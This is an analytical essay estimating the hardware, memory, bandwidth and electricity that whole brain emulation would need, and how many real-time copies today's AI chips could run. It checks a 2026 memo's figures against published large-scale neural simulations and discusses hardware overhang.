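Because memory is the limit, a simpler model of the neuron would save very little hardware. Replacing the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with integrate-and-fire ones would remove most of the remaining arithmetic, but the 170 trillion synapses would still have to be stored. Even one petabyte, the low end of the range on the report's website, fills the memory of 12,500 H100s.

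### Checking the arithmetic

The memo was written with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and warns that its appendices are mostly written by Claude and less polished than the main text. The derivation of the cost per copy is in one of those appendices, so it deserves checking.

Most of the memo holds up. It counts the benefit of 16-bit arithmetic twice, so it estimates 5,000 chips for speed when its own inputs give about 9,000. This doesn't change the number of chips required, because memory needs more than that anyway. The rounding matters slightly more. Memory of 3.5, 2 and 1 petabytes would fill 44,000, 25,000 and 12,500 H100s, and the memo rounds all three down. Its central case is closer to 25,000 chips than 20,000, which would reduce any count of copies by a fifth. If plasticity data need 32 bits, the unpruned case exceeds the top of the published range.

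The memo's weakest step is its conclusion that bandwidth stops being a limit once synapses are event-driven. It assumes that each spike arriving at a synapse moves 64 bytes in and out of memory. At one spike per second, the whole brain would need about 11,000 terabytes per second, which 3,600 H100s could deliver at their rated bandwidth. But the memo also estimates that scattered access achieves only 10 to 30 per cent of that bandwidth, which raises the number of H100s needed to between 12,000 and 36,000.

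If neurons fire three times per second, which the memo treats as the more conservative assumption, and the chips achieve a tenth of their rated bandwidth, an emulation would need about 109,000 H100s for bandwidth. It needs well under half as many, 44,000, for memory capacity. Pruning does not change this comparison because it reduces both requirements by the same proportion. So memory capacity is the limit only if neurons fire slowly or programmers find a good way to organise the data. Otherwise bandwidth is the limit, and the cost per copy could be several times the memo's central figure.

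### Links between chips

An emulation running in real time must finish each step within 100 microseconds. If a human brain is spread over 20,000 H100s, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic for them takes about 11 microseconds with 16-bit numbers. The memo gives an inferred maximum speed of about five times real time, at which each step must finish within 20 microseconds.

That estimate counts only arithmetic. The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks at least four quantities in each compartment, so each neuron has at least 40 bytes of changing data, even at 16 bits per number. Fetching those bytes for 4.3 million neurons and writing them back takes about 115 microseconds, longer than a step lasts in real time. The program would again have to advance each neuron several steps at a time, relying on the delay before its spikes reach other neurons. This would probably work, but it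 makes five times real time look like a best case.

The chips also have to exchange spikes and stay synchronized. The search for the memo found no published test of event-driven spike delivery across tens of thousands of chips, and the memo's allowance for this overhead is a guess. There is reason to expect problems because, as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains, a larger computer needs proportionally more processors, but the number of connections they need to communicate quickly grows faster.

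Michael Andregg, founder of the optical computing company Fathom Radiant, had raised the same issue at a workshop in Oxfordshire in May 2023. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he divided the hardware for an emulation into memory, processors and the links between them, and argued that most estimates overlook the links. He put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second. The summary of his talk gives no total for a human brain. Andregg thought the task might be easier than people assume if an emulation needs to reproduce only the brain's circuits, and he expected the requirements to fall over the following five to ten years.

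His price allows a rough estimate of the network's cost. If every neuron fired once per second and, in the worst case, each of its 2,000 synapses were on a different chip and needed a separate eight-byte message, the traffic would come to about 11 million gigabits per second. The equipment to carry it would cost $110 million, while the 20,000 H100s would cost several hundred million dollars. On these assumptions the network would be a large expense but not the main one, and placing closely connected neurons on the same chip would reduce it.

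Delay is harder to fix with money. All the chips must wait for the slowest message before continuing, and buying more chips adds messages and lengthens the wait. If the links were too slow, the same 20,000 chips would hold one slow copy, and spare memory elsewhere would not speed it up.

### Biology outside the reference model

Zanichelli and colleagues stress that neither of their models is an upper bound. Both omit glial cells and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that spread through tissue and alter how large groups of neurons behave. They add that a highly realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

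Modelling glia could require much more hardware because it would take up memory, the resource that is already short. At the 2023 workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that other speakers had ignored glia, although by his count they make up 80 per cent of the cells in the cortex. He also said that nobody has good computational models of what glia do, which makes it hard to estimate how much hardware they would need. The roadmap's guess was that modelling glial signals in detail would require at least ten times the memory. In the memo's central case, a tenfold increase would mean about 250,000 H100s per copy.

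Chemical signals that travel outside synapses may need less hardware to simulate. At the same workshop, Barry Bentley, who studies these signals, presented recordings from the roundworm *C. elegans* in which only about one per cent of neuron pairs with correlated activity had a synapse between them. Chemical signals could explain the correlations in the other pairs, but so could a third neuron driving both or a chain of synapses linking them. Foresight Institute's report also describes molecular evidence for chemical signalling outside synapses, because most of the worm's receptors for these chemicals are on cells that have no synapse with the cells releasing them.

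If the human brain is similar, an emulation would have to track those chemicals. One way is to divide the brain into small cubes and store the concentration of each chemical in each cube. A human brain contains roughly 1.2 trillion cubes ten micrometres across, about the size of a small cell body. Storing a hundred chemicals per cube at four bytes each would take about 480 terabytes, the memory of 6,000 H100s. That adds about a quarter to the central case. Finer cubes would need more memory, but even this crude version would cover far more chemical signalling than either reference model.

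Extra compartments increase arithmetic rather than memory. Event-driven updating can't reduce this arithmetic, because every compartment needs a new voltage at every step. With five compartments per neuron, the cells need 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With 100, they would need 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 46,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, roughly as many as the unpruned model needs for its memory. With 500, arithmetic for the neurons alone would need about 230,000 H100s, more than ten times the memo's central estimate for an entire emulation.

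## What the largest brain simulations have achieved

All of these estimates are theoretical, but they can be checked against the speeds that several teams have measured when running large neural simulations. Some of the simulated networks had as many neurons as a human brain, and others were smaller but much more detailed. None of them is an emulation of a particular person's brain. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole human brain, so the teams had to make up most of the wiring.

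### Networks with 86 billion simple neurons

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, built at Fudan University in Shanghai and run on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). Simulating one second of brain activity took 118.8 seconds when the neurons fired 30 times per second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times per second, and 65 seconds at 7. The 65-second figure is the fairest to use because 7 spikes per second is the closest of the three rates to those in a real cortex.

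Cutting the firing rate to less than a quarter reduced the program's running time by less than half. Extrapolating this trend suggests that the network would still run about 50 times slower than real time if almost no neurons fired. The 2026 memo's 25-fold saving from event-driven synapses depends on most of the work disappearing when neurons are silent, but in this program most of it remained.

The chips also ran far below their rated speed of 9 trillion FLOP/s each. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), another paper on the same run, reports that each chip reached 0.15 trillion FLOP/s in the fastest part of the calculation. While adding up incoming spikes, each chip reached only two or three billion FLOP/s, about 0.03 per cent of its rating. The cause was scattered memory access, which the memo also allowed for.

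The published synapse count may be too high. The network had about 17 billion neurons with 1,000 incoming connections each, and 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum with 100 each. That makes 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published total. The total may count every connection twice, because the model had two kinds of receptor for each of its two transmitters. If so, the network had a seventh of a human brain's synapses, whereas the published total implies more than a quarter.

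A larger simulation followed on LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes (the individual computers within it). The abstract gives an arithmetic speed of 24.4 quadrillion FLOP/s, which is 1.1 per cent of those nodes' theoretical maximum. It does not give the simulation's speed relative to real time.

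This run bears on whether tens of thousands of processors can exchange spikes efficiently, which the memo left open. The average message was only 357 bytes, and a network link needs packets of several thousand bytes to work near full speed. So the program bundles messages going the same way and sends many of them early, during the delay before each spike is due. With these changes, the whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with the standard method.

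With that program, spreading the whole-brain network over four times as many nodes made it nearly four times faster. But a half-size network's efficiency fell to 71 per cent on all 18,432 nodes, because each node had too little calculation left to do while it waited for messages. Any attempt to reach real time by adding more chips will run into the same problem.

### A mouse cortex in detail

The most detailed large simulation so far models a mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds.

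The detail is uneven. Neulite, the project's own site, describes the neurons as "perisomatic", meaning they have active ion channels only around the cell body and their branches are treated as passive cables. The synapses cannot learn, and Arkhipov also listed neuromodulators and detailed sensory input as missing.

Arkhipov thought that a macaque brain, with six billion neurons, would fit in Fugaku's memory. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, though, the simulation would run about 20,000 times slower than real time.

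### Projections and brain-like chips

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports running a network of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. This was the largest network the team ran. To study bigger ones, they had four GPUs each build only the part it would hold in a larger network, which measures memory use and setup time without simulating any spikes. A network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, is so far only a projection for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, although Futurism reported that the team had demonstrated it.

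This simulation supports the memo's memory figures. In the densest version, each 64-gigabyte GPU held about 3.8 billion synapses, or at most 17 bytes per synapse. The memo's figure is 16 bytes, although that includes storage for quantities that change over time, which the simulated synapses did not have.

The figures given earlier for Intel's neuromorphic machine, Hala Point, are for the number of neurons and synapses it can hold, not results from a brain simulation. The closest to a human-scale test of neuromorphic hardware is a network that IBM designed for its TrueNorth chip, with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses. IBM ran it on an ordinary supercomputer, 388 times slower than real time, so the run shows what the design could hold but not how fast the chips would be. Lu and colleagues doubt that existing neuromorphic systems could run a model like theirs, partly because there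 is too little hardware and partly because the brain's long-range connections are so uneven.

The table lists the main runs, including an earlier one on Japan's K computer from the survey in Lu and colleagues.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
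| Human brain, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes | No figure in the abstract |
| Network designed for TrueNorth | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | IBM Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| Cortex, K computer | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Patches of macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Integrate-and-fire | 32 GPUs | 15 |
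| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |

### The hardware for a human brain in real time

Suppose that efficiency stayed the same at any size, so that 65 times as many GPUs would run the Fudan network 65 times faster. Raising the number of synapses to 170 trillion as well gives

14,012 GPUs × 65 × (170 ÷ 47.8) ≈ 3.2 million GPUs

These older chips each read about a terabyte per second from memory, a third of the H100's rate, so 3.2 million of them match about 1.1 million H100s in bandwidth. In rated arithmetic speed, they match 435,000. Bandwidth is the better guide because the Fudan team found that memory access and communication, not arithmetic, limited the simulation. If the published synapse count is double the true one, both H100 figures double.

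The macaque run leads to nearly the same estimate. It used 32 Nvidia GPUs, each with about the same bandwidth as a Fudan chip, to simulate 24 billion synapses 15 times slower than real time. At that rate, simulating 170 trillion synapses in real time would take 3.4 million GPUs. The close agreement is partly luck, but the two teams used different software and very different networks.

The 2008 roadmap's method, which counts operations, gave 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 25,000 H100s, for a spiking network with 170 trillion synapses. The measured requirement is over 40 times that. It is also higher than the memo's estimates, even though the memo's neurons are far more complicated than Fudan's. The measured requirement is slightly above the top of the memo's range for a clock-driven emulation and more than 50 times the memo's central estimate of 20,000 H100s for an event-driven one.

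Wang and Aimone (2024) were more optimistic in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*. They noted that the Fudan run had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine (one that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), and concluded that the largest existing machines are in the right range for modelling every synapse. That is reasonable if the simulation can run slowly. But their comparison leaves out that the Fudan run was 65 times slower than real time, so by their figures a real-time simulation of the whole brain would take about 65 exascale machines.

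They also expected that adding branches and learning might eventually make neurons take more computation than synapses. The Fugaku run suggests that this could happen. Feng and colleagues estimate that it ran at 7.31 quadrillion FLOP/s. It took 32 seconds to simulate each second, so it used about 26 billion operations per neuron per simulated second. The five-compartment neuron in Zanichelli and colleagues' report needs 3.45 million operations per simulated second. With 500 compartments at the same rate for each, it would need 345 million, and the Fugaku figure is about 75 times that. More kinds of ion channel and shorter time steps may account for some of the difference.

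Simulating 86 billion neurons of this kind would take 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about twice the corrected figure for the roadmap's electrophysiology level. That is equivalent to 33 million H100s running at full speed. But Fugaku delivered less than 2 per cent of its rated speed on this task, and at that efficiency the simulation would need about 1.8 billion H100s. The true requirement is probably lower, because four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny cells with few branches. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex would reduce the figure by a factor of five.

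Better software could greatly reduce these numbers. On the K computer, one team needed 82,944 nodes and 2,482 seconds to simulate a second of activity in a network of 11.1 trillion synapses. The later run in the table had more than twice as many synapses but took 322 seconds on fewer nodes, a 22-fold improvement per synapse on the same hardware. Better programming accounts for only part of this, because the later network mostly connected nearby neurons, which reduces long-distance traffic. Still, the Fudan figure reflects what 2020s research software needs rather than a limit set by the chips.

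The memo's figure of 20,000 H100s, by contrast, assumes a program that nobody has written. For now it seems safer to treat that figure as a target and to use something like a million H100s as the requirement for running a human-sized network of simple neurons in real time. The larger figure is closer to what has been demonstrated, but no one has shown that a network this size can run in real time on any number of chips. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, the Seattle research centre where Arkhipov works, said a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre, which is compatible with either number.

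### Random wiring

The Fudan network started from brain scans of Jianfeng Feng, the study's senior author. The scans divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across, and a cube of cortex holds over 800,000 neurons. The scans show roughly how much grey matter is in each cube and how strongly the cubes connect. The program chose individual connections at random to match these cube-level averages.

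Next, the team adjusted the strength of the synapses until the model's predicted blood-flow signals resembled Feng's. The correlation was 0.93 at rest. While Feng rated pictures, it was 0.98 in the visual region where the team had fed in his recorded signal, but averaged 0.53 over the whole brain.

This is a weak test of whether the model works like Feng's brain. The team fitted a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons, and used the results to draw random synapse strengths for the full-sized one. They report that networks of different sizes produced highly consistent signals. So the blood-flow test can hardly distinguish one set of random connections from another, whereas a person's memories presumably depend on exactly which connections they have. The simulation's error also grows the longer it runs. With steps of one millisecond, the voltages were already about 5 per cent off after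 one second.

Random wiring also reduces the memory a simulation needs. If a random-number generator chose the synapses and they never change, the program doesn't need to store them, because it can run the generator again from the same starting number whenever a neuron fires. In tests on part of the LineShine network, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. An emulation has to store every synapse, because its connections come from a particular brain and no formula will reproduce them.

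In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a fruit fly model with 139,255 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model makes a simulated body walk, turn and groom, but it cannot form memories.

The fly models, though, are weak evidence of how much hardware a human emulation would need. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one GPU can simulate an entire insect nervous system. A human brain has 3.4 million times as many synapses as Eon's fly, but the number of GPUs can't simply be scaled up by the same factor. At 16 bytes per synapse, the fly fills only one per cent of an H100's memory. It also fits on a single chip, so it avoids the traffic between chips that takes so much effort to manage in the human-scale runs.

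## How many copies today's hardware could run

If a working human emulation existed now, in December 2026, its owners would have to use AI data centres to run as many real-time copies as possible. The LineShine nodes that ran the CerebroSim network have a theoretical maximum of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the world's AI chips together have over a thousand times that. Home computers also have a lot of processing power in total, but their internet connections are far too slow for chips that must exchange spikes within about a millisecond.

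### The stock of AI chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips take weeks or months to install. About 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or 12 million if it is six.

A figure for late 2026 has to be estimated from sales growth. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the growth during the 2023 surge at roughly sixfold in *The Epoch Brief*. Since the stock tripled in 2025, about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Sales 2.5 times as large would add 33 million in 2026, for a total of a little over 50 million. About 40 million of these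 are running now if the delay between sale and use is one quarter, or just over 30 million if it is two.

According to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom delivered about 800,000 of the AI chips it produces for Google in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Together, those chips have the computing power of two million H100s.

Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, so all of these numbers are estimates. Most of the confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The database leaves out smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Neither omission should matter much, because the large chipmakers dominate the market and most of the chips are only a year or two old.

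### The memo's worldwide count

The 2026 memo also uses a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026. The number comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which predicted that the stock would grow 2.25-fold per year and reach 100 million by the end of 2027. The sales data now support the 2026 figure, at least for chips in operation.

The memo's central estimate is that each emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the whole stock of 40 million H100-equivalents could run 2,000 emulations, and one per cent of it could run 20. Across the memo's range of estimates, the whole stock could run between 1,000 and 4,000. Correcting the memo's rounding of the memory requirement raises the central estimate to 25,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, which lowers the central count to 1,600.

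All of these counts assume an efficient program that nobody has written. Existing simulations imply that a human-sized network of simple neurons would need about a million H100s. At that rate, the world's entire stock could run about 40 copies, and one per cent of it would be too little for one copy.

One per cent also sounds smaller than it is. It comes to 400,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of what SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was using for all its work at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives that figure along with estimates for four other leading developers. Dividing each by the two costs gives:

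| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Copies at 20,000 each | Copies at one million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 87 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 79 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 50 | 1.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 31 | 0.6 |

These fleets have grown since then. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Even so, by the memo's estimate of the computing power each copy needs, an emulation project inside a leading AI company could probably have run dozens of copies a year ago if the company had stopped all its other work. By the higher estimate, it could have run at most one.

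Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the total to Google. If Google has kept that share, it now has enough for about 500 copies at the memo's central estimate of the computing each copy needs. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The number of copies in the first months would therefore depend on decisions by a few companies, most of them under US jurisdiction.

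### The same chips at each level of detail

If each of the 40 million chips performed like an H100 running a brain model, the whole stock would provide 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and 3.2 million terabytes of memory. The table shows how many copies each total could support, based on estimates of what one copy needs. The chips could run only the smaller of the two numbers, because every copy needs both computation and memory.

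| Cost estimate | FLOP/s per copy | Copies, by speed | Copies, by memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap level 3, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2.7 million | 64,000 |
| Roadmap level 4, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2,700 | 400 |
| Memo's central case, event-driven and able to learn | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ (16-bit) | over 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues' detailed model, clock-driven | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 190 | 1,200 |
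| Roadmap level 5, electrophysiology, corrected | 10²¹ | 2.7 | 320 |
| Roadmap level 5, as published | 10²² | a quarter of one | 320 |
| Roadmap level 6, metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1/3,700 of one | 3 |

The speed column runs from millions of copies to a tiny fraction of one, a range of ten orders of magnitude, which is far larger than any plausible error in counting chips. If Epoch AI's total were wrong by a factor of two, every number in the table would double or halve, and the answer for each level of detail would stay in roughly the same range. A hundredfold error in the computing power needed per copy would change the number of copies as much as about five years of growth in chip sales at the present rate. The world could run hundreds of emulations at level 4 but only about three at level 5, and both levels had serious support at the 2007 workshop.

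The only row with millions of copies drops from 2.7 million to 64,000 when memory is included. The roadmap allowed 50 terabytes for each level 3 copy, which would fill 625 H100s, while the arithmetic needs only 15. Level 3 tracks average activity in groups of neurons and may lose too much detail to count as an emulation. The memo also cites 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as Joseph Carlsmith's central 2020 estimate of the speed needed to match the brain's cognitive work. A program that matched a person's abilities at that speed need not be an emulation, so 2.7 million is better read as a count of human-level programs than of copied people.

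Hardware that can run only a fraction of a copy in real time can still run one copy more slowly, provided the model fits in memory. Using the published level 5 figure, all the AI chips in the world working together could run one emulation at about a quarter of real-time speed. A level 6 emulation would fit in about a third of the world's memory but would take an hour to simulate one second.

Real chips couldn't work together like that. A signal in optical fibre travels only 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which is about how long many spikes take to reach the next neuron. The chips emulating one brain in real time therefore have to be in the same data centre or a few neighbouring ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and stood at 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. If the trend has held, the largest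 now has around 1.5 million.

That site could hold 75 copies at the memo's central estimate of the computing power each copy needs. At a million chips per copy, the world total of 40 copies is misleading, because very few sites could hold even one. The corrected level 5 figure is 15 million H100s per copy, ten times as many as the largest site has, so the number of copies that could run in real time at that level is probably zero rather than the table's 2.7.

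### Why the H100-equivalent can mislead

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100.

The memo's 67 trillion FLOP/s is the H100's 32-bit speed without its matrix circuits. Multiplying it by 40 million H100-equivalents gives 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but this assumes that newer chips have improved as much at non-matrix work as at matrix work. Chip designers have concentrated on the matrix circuits, so the real total for brain models is probably lower.

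The unit also doesn't measure memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processor as the H100, but Epoch AI notes that it has 76 per cent more memory. Holding two petabytes, the memo's central case, takes 25,000 H100s or about 14,000 H200s. If memory capacity is the limit, a stock of only H200s could therefore run about three-quarters more copies than the same number of H100s.

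AI companies have a similar measurement problem, since running a language model also depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that includes both. Using it, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Emulations might benefit from some of this extra growth, though a brain's connections are much less regular than a language model's.

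### Counting from the world's memory

The memory in AI chips is mostly high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place right beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that the total has been growing 4.1-fold per year. If that figure describes roughly the end of 2025, as the figure of 20 million H100-equivalents does, each H100-equivalent had 3.5 terabytes per second of bandwidth. An actual H100 has about 3, so converting chips to H100-equivalents by computing speed also represents their bandwidth fairly well.

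Each copy of the detailed clock-driven model needs 27 million terabytes per second, so all the AI chips shipped in about four years could run between two and three copies.

The stock has grown since. If bandwidth increased 2.5-fold during 2026, in line with chip sales, it would now be about 175 million terabytes per second. If it kept to its longer trend of 4.1-fold, it would be about 290 million. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't give the memory's capacity, but assuming the H100's ratio of about 25 gigabytes for each terabyte per second, the total would be between 4.4 and 7.2 million terabytes. These are the resulting counts for the same brain model:

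| What limits the number | Each copy needs | Copies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, reading every synapse at every step | 27 million TB/s | 6 to 11 |
| Bandwidth, computing ten steps per reading | 2.7 million TB/s | 65 to 105 |
| Bandwidth, event-driven, 3 spikes per second, chips at a tenth of rated bandwidth | 330,000 TB/s | 500 to 900 |
| Bandwidth, event-driven, 1 spike per second, chips at 30 per cent | 36,000 TB/s | 4,800 to 8,000 |
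| Capacity, no pruning | 3,500 TB | 1,250 to 2,050 |
| Capacity, moderate pruning | 2,000 TB | 2,200 to 3,600 |

The numbers include chips that have shipped but are not yet running, so the true numbers would be perhaps a fifth lower. After that adjustment, the memo's estimate of 2,000 copies looks about right if neurons fire slowly and programmers organise the data well, because capacity is then the limit. If neurons fire more often and the data is scattered, bandwidth limits the number to several hundred. A program that updates every synapse continually would allow at most a hundred copies.

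For this one model, the same hardware could run between about six copies and a few thousand, depending on how well someone writes the program. That range is narrower than the range across levels of detail, but much wider than the uncertainty about how many chips exist.

### The memory shortage

Memory is the component an emulation would need most, and it is also the hardest to get. According to Epoch AI, memory replaced packaging (joining processors and memory into a finished chip) as the bottleneck in AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of that year's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value. Prices jumped in early 2026 when demand exceeded supply.

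HBM also takes factory capacity away from ordinary memory. TrendForce, a market research company, reports that making one gigabyte of HBM uses as much capacity as making four gigabytes of ordinary memory. At that ratio, making the two petabytes of HBM for one emulation would displace eight petabytes of ordinary memory, enough for half a million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

AI's demand for hardware is still rising. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and humans 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' language models. Much of the agents' share is text they have already processed and are reusing, and storing the results of that processing takes up memory.

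Emulations would therefore have to outbid AI agents for the same chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run, based on the expected supply of HBM, which they too regard as the limit. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions with the most capable current models, and about 1.9 billion with a cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their total includes chips that don't exist yet, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the few thousand emulations that all of today's chips could hold.

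The memory shortage makes it harder to add copies quickly. Unless pruning worked, a project that needed more memory would have to wait for factories to make it or take chips from existing users. If it needed more arithmetic instead, it could perhaps write better code.

### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents gives about 1.1 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. An emulation running on 20,000 H100-equivalents would therefore draw about 22 megawatts, and the memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 gives 11 to 44 megawatts.

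Actual H100s would use somewhat more power, because newer chips do more work per watt. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips, so 20,000 H100s would need about 28 megawatts. They could need less if memory is the limit, because much of each chip's arithmetic circuitry would then be idle, though an idle chip still uses a good deal of power.

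One emulation would use 22 megawatts, about a million times as much power as a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The same power would supply around 17,000 average American homes, based on Epoch AI's comparison of data centres with households.

Running 2,000 copies would use every AI chip in the world and take 44 gigawatts. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of the total power for AI computing in mid-2026, which is tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. One per cent of the chips could run 20 copies on about 440 megawatts, well within the capacity of one large data centre.

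Power, as well as chips, would soon limit how many less efficient emulations could run. A copy that needed a million H100-equivalents would draw 1.1 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A copy would draw around 16 gigawatts at the corrected level 5 figure and around 160 gigawatts at the published one, the latter being several times what all the world's AI chips use now.

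## Why a late breakthrough would leave spare hardware

All these counts assume that a working emulation exists today. If the first one arrives decades from now, computers will have improved, and its owners may be able to run far more copies. That depends on what caused the delay, because there will be little hardware to spare if everyone was waiting for better computers.

### The argument about AI

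Shulman and Sandberg (2010) worked out this idea for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They started from a forecast, made in various forms by Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and others, that computers more powerful than the brain would be cheap within several decades, that someone would write human-level AI software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

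Good hardware may not lead to good software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI depends on rare insights that must come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

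If a lack of insight delays AI, hardware will keep improving after it is good enough to run AI, and whoever finally writes the software can run many copies at once, or fewer copies that are faster or larger. If a lack of hardware is what delays it, the developers will have little to spare for a second copy.

Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

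He hoped that brain emulation would not have to arrive abruptly. Researchers could work harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that computing power would be the last requirement met and the number of emulations would start small. That plan would fail if neuroscience stalled.

For emulation, though, a late and smooth transition is quite possible, because sufficient computing power may itself be slow to arrive. When Sandberg replaced the usual curve for hardware progress in his 2014 forecasting model with a plain exponential, computers improved so slowly that emulation typically arrived in the next century. Hardware was generally the last requirement met in those runs, and the overhang was mild. A late date is therefore a sign of spare hardware only if scanning or neuroscience caused the delay.

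### How quickly spare hardware builds up

A simple formula gives the number of copies that a fixed budget could run:

copies at arrival = 10^(delay ÷ years per tenfold improvement)

The delay runs from the year that budget could first pay for one real-time copy to the year the first emulation works. With no delay, the exponent is zero and the budget pays for one copy.

After a 20-year delay, a budget that once paid for one copy could pay for about 1,300 if hardware followed the 2008 roadmap's slow trend for ordinary computers, or 250,000 if it followed the fast trend for supercomputers. The table adds shorter delays and two memory trends. The bandwidth row uses Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of 1.6-fold growth every two years and assumes that chip prices stay the same.

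| What limits the number of copies | Years per tenfold improvement | Copies after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, ordinary computers | 6.4 | 6 | 37 | 1,300 |
| Speed, supercomputers | 3.7 | 22 | 500 | 250,000 |
| Memory capacity, 2008 trend | 4.8 | 11 | 120 | 15,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 9.8 | 3 | 10 | 110 |

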